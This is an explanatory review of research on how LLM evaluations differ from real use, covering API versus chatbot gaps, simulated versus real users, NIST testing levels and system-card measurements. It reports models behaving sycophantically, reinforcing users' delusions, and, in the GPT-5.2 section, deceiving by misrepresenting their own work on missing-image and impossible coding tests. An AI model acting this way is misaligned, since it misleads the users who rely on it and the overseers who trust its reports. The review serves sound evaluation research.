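Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than is justified, and it is one of the areas where personalisation and error are hardest to separate. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 38 US students to use the study's chatbot instead of their usual one for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and their conversation histories averaged about 34,000 tokens.

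The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The researchers tested each model without history, with the students' real conversations, and with "memory profiles", summaries of a user that a model writes from the conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without history and the estimated change, in percentage points, when each kind of history was added.

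| Model | No history | Real conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

For the first three models, a short summary had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. But the summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Testing the instruction with an empty profile would help separate the two effects.

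A fourth condition served as a control, which the imitation histories lacked. It used unrelated, model-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks. Although these contained nothing about the student, they still raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the effect of real conversations on these models may therefore come from having any long text in the prompt. The figures for Llama are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the real histories after the model responded to them with gibberish.

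Jain and colleagues also studied whether models adapt political explanations to a user's views. Two models explained policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history. The students rated, from 1 to 4, how closely each explanation matched their own politics. History alone made no clear difference to the average rating. But the better a model could infer a student's politics, the closer the student rated its explanations to their own views. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing.

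Students gave the two explanations different ratings about half the time. This doesn't establish that personalisation was common, because two explanations written without any history might also have received different ratings, and the students never compared such a pair. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have become inconsistent in long contexts. Even where the effect is clearly personalisation, people may disagree about whether a political explanation should match the reader's views.

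The researchers controlled everything that each model received, so the design isolates the effect of the prompt text well. The results apply less directly to real products, because the memory systems of commercial chatbots are not available through an API. The researchers had to build a simple version, and the commercial systems may select and use information differently.

### The same products with memory switched off

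The other additions can matter even when a product knows nothing about the user. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions from nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. This audit was larger than the study of 800 accounts and was led by a different Wang, but Ho and Koyejo worked on both. For the audit, the researchers switched off memory, opened a new chat for every question, and submitted each question through the website and the API within seconds. They ran every question five times on each route.

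Answers from the API were more accurate than those from the websites by 3.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also slightly more consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API, compared with 94.8% on the websites. The largest accuracy gap was on a measure of sycophancy, and the average gap on the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points.

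These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% on the website. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% on the same test through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead on the website. Rankings changed most where scores were close together. On a difficult test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the rankings were almost identical through both routes.

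Wang, Baumann and colleagues write that switching between the API and a user account can reduce accuracy as much as going back a full model version. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off scored slightly lower on average across the nine benchmarks than the older GPT-5.3. Going back a version would therefore not have reduced average accuracy. The 3.4-point difference is better evidence on its own.

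The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts. This lowered the consistency of the API's answers to about the websites' level but barely changed the accuracy gap. In one case it made the gap much wider. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3% on a sentence-completion test on the website and 88.3% through the API, but only 63.0% through the API with the copied system prompt. Changing the temperature and related settings made no significant difference to accuracy either.

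These attempts do not rule out the system prompt as a cause, because the copies may have been incomplete or out of date. Filters and server software could also contribute, and nobody outside the companies can confirm that a website and an API run the same model. The audit is therefore good evidence that API scores were usually a little too high for these products, but it does not show why.

The sycophancy test used pairs of posts from the same Reddit forum. One post describes a conflict from the side of the person the forum supported, and the other tells the same story from the opposite side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong has judged the same events inconsistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% on the website.

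Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, applied the same test to 1,000 pairs and also measured whether models softened criticism or validated bad behaviour. Sycophancy was usually more common on the websites of the four products they tested than through their APIs. DeepSeek was an exception, supporting both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API but 43% on its website. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 studies had relied mainly on APIs, so those studies probably underestimated sycophancy for some products and overestimated it for others.

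Answers from the two routes may also differ in wording but have almost the same substance. Pu and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API. With GPT-5.3, replies averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and 98% of ChatGPT's replies invited the patient to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the API's replies included such an invitation more often, in 99% of cases compared with 67% for ChatGPT. Correcting API results for this difference based on GPT-5.3 would therefore have made the results for GPT-5.4 less accurate.

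The clinical content changed much less. For GPT-5.3, the diagnoses, tests and other medical concepts mentioned in replies overlapped by 61.5% between ChatGPT and the API, compared with 65.3% between repeated replies through the same route. An ordinary test that repeated each question would have shown most of this variation. But the overlap only measures which concepts replies mention, and two replies can mention the same test while giving opposite advice about whether to have it.

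### Twenty-turn conversations by both routes

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared API access with ordinary user accounts over longer conversations. They adapted SpiralBench, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. A language model plays a trusting, suggestible user. It opens with a fixed message, such as a claim that small signs in everyday noise are answering the user's thoughts, then talks to the chatbot for 20 turns, following the chatbot's lead.

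The researchers sent 14 opening messages to GPT-4o and GPT-5, each through an API and through ChatGPT, which made 56 conversations in total. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message by hand and used temporary chats, which excluded memory. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3 and added up the ratings, so a reply with two mild pieces of flattery and one strong endorsement of a delusion would score 5 for harmful behaviour. The table shows the average scores per turn.

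| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but only 3.3 in ChatGPT. An API test would have correctly shown that GPT-5 was safer, but it would have overstated the improvement in ChatGPT.

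The gap for GPT-4o is much larger than chance would usually produce. The evidence for an opposite gap in GPT-5 is much weaker. The difference in harmful behaviour is only 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.8 if the conversations are independent. The difference in helpful behaviour, 1.83, is less than twice its standard error.

The grading adds uncertainty, because the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on suggestions of outside help (0.68) but hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09), often because one of them had labelled the same words as reinforcing a delusion. Combining the behaviours into harmful and helpful groups raised the correlation to 0.52. GPT-5, which also graded every reply, agreed with each assistant better than the assistants agreed with each other. The main results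 were the same whichever grader the researchers used, so one person's judgement is unlikely to have produced them.

Both routes excluded memory, so the gap must come from something else, such as the system prompt, filters, settings or model version. GPT-4o tended to reinforce delusions and raise the emotional stakes more through the API at the start, but the two routes converged after about turn 15, possibly because ChatGPT's standing instructions had less influence as the conversation grew. But the simulated user responded to whatever the chatbot wrote, so the later turns no longer compare replies to the same messages.

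### Changes that reach only one route

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with SpiralBench's original results from August, using the same 14 opening messages and GPT-5 as the grader. Through the API, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but far more helpful than harmful behaviour in October. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which suggests that a change in the test itself did not cause the reversal.

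OpenAI describes this API model as the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT, so the model behind the name can change. A safety score published for it in August would have described a model that behaved quite differently by October. The comparison uses only one conversation per opening message on each date, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise. The comparison includes no ChatGPT conversations from August, so it cannot show whether users saw the same change.

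In another case, the product changed while the API did not. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups and migration from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, it consistently gave 70 to 75. The API's average was 24.8 on both occasions. xAI published no explanation, although its head, Elon Musk, had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts.

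A newer version, Grok 4.1 Fast, later changed in the opposite direction. It averaged about 75 through the API in both November 2025 and February 2026, but its average on the web fell from 71.7 to 5.5. Thirteen of the fifteen web replies in February contained only a 0, which may have been a malfunction. Someone who ran only the API test on both dates would have concluded that nothing had changed.

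The study shows that a product can drift while API tests remain stable. A test of basic scientific knowledge would also have missed the change, because two control statements, one well established and one long disproved, received appropriate scores every time. The study covers a single claim, with few web replies in each round, so it does not show how often products change like this.

A company can avoid this problem by running its fixed test questions through its own finished product. This is harder for outsiders. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the websites. At that rate, the 1,770 questions needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% would take about 35 hours for each version. A website's terms of service may also forbid automated testing.

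## Trials with real people in place of simulated users

Even when a company runs its test questions through the finished product, it does not learn what happens when customers write the questions. To find out, researchers recruit people and have them use a model to complete a task with a known answer. They also give the task to the model alone, and sometimes to a simulated user that can consult the model. The differences between the scores measure how much a person's involvement raises or lowers the score.

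Suppose the rail assistant names the right refund in 90% of cases when it receives all the facts in one message, 80% when a simulated customer has to explain the case, and 60% when recruited people do. The score drops 30 points with real people, but a test with the simulated customer would have revealed only 10 points of that drop. A control group that uses the company's website instead shows whether the assistant helps. If that group finds the right refund 65% of the time, customers would be slightly better off without the assistant.

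### A randomised trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

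The Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a Cohere model that searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. Participants chose one of five services, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer about conditions counted as right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

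The team also gave the scenarios straight to the three models, and repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without a model (control) | More often than people with a model | About as often as people with a model |

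The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people given a chatbot. Because participants were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that people did worse on that task with these three models than with their usual sources. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Counting a single match as enough favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models alone named more, the scoring accounts for part of the 60-point gap between them and the participants. The gap is much smaller for choosing a service, where everyone gave one answer. For Llama 3, which chose the right service 48.8% of the time on its own, that smaller gap could be due to chance.

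### What users left out and what models got wrong

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with 91% to 99% of replies when they were given the whole scenario. This gap suggests that the models often weren't told about important symptoms. At least half of the people who did receive a relevant suggestion did not include one in their final answer.

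Inattention is only one possible reason for the second loss. Another is that participants had no good way to tell the models' correct suggestions from the wrong ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

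Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail, much as models did in the sharded conversations. In another, the model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

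Two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain received different advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed one person's message, which described the sudden onset of "the worst headache ever", a stiff neck and an inability to tolerate light. GPT-4o told this user to go to the emergency room. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), the other person described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot recommended lying down in a darkened room.

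This looks like inconsistency, and repeating both messages would show whether the wording or chance caused the difference. Repeating them would not reveal the more common problem, which is that the user leaves out a symptom. A model that responds sensibly to an incomplete description has not drifted, contradicted itself or made anything up, but the patient may still go to the wrong place for care.

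### Whether exams or simulated patients would have given warning

For comparison, the Oxford team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly reached the 60% needed to pass. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of people who named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it named a relevant condition.

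Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results, so they were of little use for predicting which scenarios would go badly. This finding is less certain than the first because there were only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, and scores based on so few questions are noisy enough to hide a moderate relationship.

The simulated patients came closer to people's average on naming conditions, but they failed on different scenarios. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did, whereas real people were more divided. Where simulated patients' accuracy in choosing a service was 10 points higher, real people's was only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' accuracy was unrelated. A developer who used simulated patients to find the most dangerous scenarios would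 often have picked the wrong ones.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) came closest to a benchmark that predicts results with people. The researchers gave participants 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, and let them consult GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B in their own words. Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer. The researchers also scored each model alone, and people without a model.

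Many benchmark runs require a model to reply with a single letter. In one such test, scores differed by an average of 21 percentage points from those of people using the same model. When the models could answer freely and a second model picked out the chosen option, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the apparent gap therefore came from the answer format, which a tester can easily change.

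On the mathematics questions, people using Llama scored about as well as Llama did alone. The benchmark would have predicted their average score correctly, but partly because two effects cancelled out. People left out information that the benchmark prompt contained, and they also caught some of the model's mistakes. Across all subjects, people with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% of questions and better on 44%. The question-by-question correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.45. It would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if the scores had differed only by chance.

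GPT-4o made fewer mistakes for people to catch, and on 57% of questions, people using it did worse than it did alone. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people got a question wrong even though GPT-4o always answered it correctly by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In most of them, the person's first prompt did not closely copy the question, and some prompts left out a figure needed for the calculation.

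Even so, the models helped. People who answered first alone and then with a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The choice of model mattered less than it did on the benchmark. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used them. A company might reasonably choose a cheaper model on that evidence.

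### Simulated and real customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people. They kept the same agent, built on GPT-5.2, and the same 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran 31 simulated users for comparison. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8% of the time.

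The simulated customers were easier to serve than the real ones. In one case, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave details only when asked and took eight turns, while GPT-4o in the same role took three. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

To measure such differences, the researchers compare how often a simulator (M) and people (H) do something:

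similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, which gives a similarity score of about 48 (100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3). The overall index averages four groups of these scores with two other scores, which measure how well the simulator matches people's success rates and their ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

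Instructing a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also far too hesitant, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Success was hard to define. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one, but people judged 70.6% of the interactions that failed this check to be successful. Errors in the benchmark's answer keys may explain part of the disagreement. But customers can't see the database, so user ratings alone could also miss cases where the agent claimed to issue a refund but didn't.

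Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that testing with simulated customers understated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks and an agent built on GPT-4o. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

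Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs and compared the results with real people against those same runs. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵), and the task would probably look easier if tested again. Because the researchers picked equal numbers of tasks from six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, the simulated average was 50% by design. The average with US participants was 45.2%, so simulation overstated success by about 5 percentage points overall.

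Simulated results were further from real ones for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The gap, ignoring its direction, averaged 20.3 points across the difficulty levels for the first group and 11.7 for the second. Success rates were also lower for the first group, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was more often at fault. A developer relying on the simulated conversations might work on the agent's accuracy when its larger problem was not noticing misunderstandings.

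### When a simulated user is good enough

A simulator can give every assistant too high a score and still rank them correctly. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) studied this using 909 conversations in which people worked with nine models on mathematics problems or documents. They gave each simulated user a profile of a real participant, including habits such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification. This raised the correlation between simulated and human rankings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

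The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones, but the profiles came from the participants' own conversations, so a developer would have to collect some human data first. When two participants worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model, only one reached the right answer in 35.3% of cases. Developers cannot expect a simulator to reproduce a result that varies so much between people.

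Researchers have also trained simulators on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants score lower with such simulators, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also measured lower success with specialised simulators, but thought the simulators played their parts badly. Some began by introducing themselves as the customer-service agent. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that a simulator is realistic.

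Newer simulators are better but still don't match people. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), UserLM-2.0 produced 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but real conversations still led it by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on covering the task. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones, which makes it hard to test how a chatbot responds to a complaint.

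### Three levels of testing at NIST

The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three ways that NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests the same application. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts to confirm claimed abilities. In red teaming, people put the application under stress by trying to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose so that NIST can study regular use.

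*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip. Annotators judged the conversations, and participants filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) published three examples of the resulting risk scores, which run from 0 to 10, with higher scores for less valid and reliable applications.

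| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Measured risk was lower in model testing than in field testing for two applications and much higher for the third. But the field scores include questionnaire responses and answers to some extra questions for annotators. On the five questions that annotators answered at every level, the field averages are 2.13, 2.88 and 2.84. Each difference keeps the same direction, but the gap for application B shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6.

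The high score for meal planning may be due to the prompts. There were only eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July or changes to that menu, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users probably make fewer requests like that. With so few prompts and only three published examples, the pilot is better evidence that the levels can disagree than it is evidence of which level is usually right.

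### The limits of trials

Trials take a long time. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports OpenAI as saying that it has phased out the model tested and that its newer ones are significantly better at health questions. A co-author of the trial replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to settle this, since better medical knowledge does not guarantee that a model will ask about a missing symptom.

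Cost limits how many tasks and conversations these trials can include. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on their 909 conversations, roughly twice what the far larger experiment with sharded instructions cost. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would have only a 16% chance of appearing in the Oxford trial's 1,800 chatbot conversations. These trials also use single sessions, so they don't measure memory or drift over time.

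Participants were mostly paid to act out somebody else's problem. They had no pain of their own to describe or refund to lose, so they may have given up sooner or noticed less than a real patient or customer would. Results also depend on participants' backgrounds, so the Oxford result does not extend to everyone who uses a model for diagnosis. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without.

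Trials with real patients are possible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities in under three months and randomly assigned their clinicians to work with or without a model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with a modest benefit or a slight harm. Serious failures are too rare for even a trial of this size to measure the effect precisely.

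Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The rail company could simulate customers for all its refund cases and ask real customers to try fifty of those cases before each major update.

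## What logs of real conversations show about errors and long sessions

Unlike most trials, the logs of a released product record what people wrote about their own problems, so they are the most direct evidence of how often a fault occurs in real use. But they don't include correct answers to check the responses against, and nobody controlled who used the product or what they asked for.

### From conversations to a rate

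To find out how often its assistant gives wrong refund advice, the rail company could take a random sample of one month's conversations and use software to remove names and booking numbers. A model grader would then label each reply using a rubric, a fixed description of what counts as a fault. Staff would label a few hundred of the same replies without seeing the grader's labels, to check how often the two agree.

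The last step is to calculate the share of replies or conversations that contain a fault. If 5,000 conversations contain 10,000 replies and 100 of the replies are faulty, 1% of replies contain a fault. If all 100 come from 20 long conversations, only 0.4% of conversations contain one.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used 28 "codes", each describing one behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched a code, with the three previous messages as context. A message needed a score of at least 7 to match most codes, and at least 9 to match the most serious ones.

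On a test set of 560 messages, the grader agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with that majority was 0.57, slightly below the 0.61 among the raters themselves, who often disagreed about these codes.

Rare faults are harder to count because even a low false-alarm rate can produce a large share of the flags. Two of the researchers read all 133 messages that the grader had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. If, for example, 1% of replies are wrong, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the correct ones, it will flag about 2.9% of all replies, and more than two thirds of those flags will be false alarms.

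The company can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates, since (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) gives the true 1%. But small errors in those rates can distort the result. If the company believes the false-alarm rate is 2.5% rather than 2%, it will calculate a fault rate of about 0.4%.

### What a transcript cannot settle

A reader can spot some faults from the transcript alone, such as an assistant switching from euros to pounds, or calling a ticket refundable on the third turn and non-refundable on the ninth. If the log includes tool calls, the reader can also see when the assistant claimed to have run a search but hadn't.

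A grader needs the refund policy that applied on the day of a conversation to judge whether the deadline the AI gave was false. Measuring how consistently the AI answers different customers requires requests that mean the same thing, which real customers rarely supply. A transcript also usually ends before the customer acts on the advice.

Within-session drift is especially hard to measure because the people who stay for a long conversation differ from those who leave. Imagine 900 customers with simple questions who leave after three turns, and 100 with difficult ones who stay for twenty. The assistant makes an error on 1% of turns with the first group and 10% with the second, and these rates stay constant throughout a session. In the logs, the error rate is 1.9% on the first three turns and 10% on every later turn. The increase comes entirely from the change in the mix of customers, although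 it looks like severe drift. The sharded experiments avoided this problem by giving the same task in short and long form.

### Factual errors on real ChatGPT prompts

Developers publish some of their measurements in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safety measures. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each reply and checked them for minor and major errors. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims with any error and the share of replies with at least one major error.

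People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to spot errors better than people did. This supports using the grader, but it also means the human labels were not a reliable record of which claims were correct.

The card also includes results from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. The table shows how much lower each of the newer model's error rates was in two comparisons. The SimpleQA reductions were calculated from the published scores.

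| Measure | GPT-5 main compared with GPT-4o | GPT-5 thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error, ChatGPT prompts | 26% lower | 65% lower |
| Replies with a major error, ChatGPT prompts | 44% lower | 78% lower |
| Wrong answers, SimpleQA | 10% lower | 13% lower |

The newer model does better on both kinds of test, but the improvement is much smaller on SimpleQA. The models could browse the web for the ChatGPT prompts but not for SimpleQA. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because with browsing switched off, GPT-5 thinking still made over five times fewer errors than o3 on two public benchmarks that ask for long answers. A language model wrote the questions for one of them, LongFact, so synthetic prompts did reveal the large improvement. SimpleQA's short-answer format is a more likely reason that it did not.

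A model's rank on SimpleQA can also differ from its rank on factual errors in real conversations. The smaller GPT-5 thinking-mini answered 26% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, compared with 40% for the full-size model, mainly because it often declined to answer (52% of the time, according to Kalai and colleagues). In the card for the later GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI reports that larger models tended to make fewer factual errors in real conversations. This comparison is only suggestive because the families are different, but it is a reason not to choose a model by its SimpleQA error rate alone.

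OpenAI repeated the measurement on representative prompts for its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. According to the website Aigazine, 1.1% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of replies with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. With rates this low, a few false alarms by the grader could make up much of the total, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

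### Where tests and traffic disagree

Results for deception in the GPT-5.2 card differ much more. OpenAI uses the term for replies that misrepresent what a model did or how it reasoned, including invented facts and citations. Before release, the company gave the new model to some ChatGPT users and used automated monitors to check its reasoning. It compared the results with those from tests designed to provoke deception.

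| Where OpenAI measured deception | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Questions about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Questions about a missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The constructed tests alone would suggest that the new model was less honest, but they exposed a serious new weakness that someone who saw only the traffic would miss. If one request in a thousand asked about a missing image and demanded a strict format, the rise from 34.3% to 88.8% would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. OpenAI traced part of the problem to the model prioritizing the required format, such as a single whole number, over admitting that it had no image. It also judged some of the coding failures arguably harmless.

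A fixed test can produce results close to those from real traffic when its messages resemble real ones. On one such test, GPT-5 main scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

### Conversations that users flagged

For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew its factuality test from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use. Such a sample contains many errors for its size, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how often users encounter errors.

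The sample also favours new models. If an old and a new model each get ten questions in a hundred wrong, but a different ten, users of the old model can report only its mistakes. The new model would score 100% on those ten questions despite being no better overall. People also report only the errors they notice, so the sample leaves out the false statements they believed.

GPT-5.5's reported improvement over GPT-5.4 depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by reply. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct. This presumably means that errors fell by 23%, because a claim that is already right more than about 81% of the time cannot become 23% more likely to be right. But according to the newsletter karozieminski, the chance that a reply contained any error fell by only 3%, because each reply contained more claims.

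If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, 18.3% of replies with ten claims contain an error. If a new model reduces that chance by 23%, to 1.54%, but writes thirteen claims per reply, 18.3% of replies still contain an error. The new model helps a reader who needs one date, but it may not help someone who has to check every sentence of a report.

### A public test made of conversations

Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's tests on private conversations, but HealthBench is public. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with several turns, between a chatbot and either a member of the public or a health professional. A grader scores the model's next reply against criteria specific to that conversation. HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' work. Factual accuracy is only one part of what both benchmarks measure, which is the general quality and safety of health advice.

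Longer replies can satisfy more of HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. GPT-5.1's replies averaged 4,222 characters, so this adjustment lowered its score from 64.2 to 50.9.

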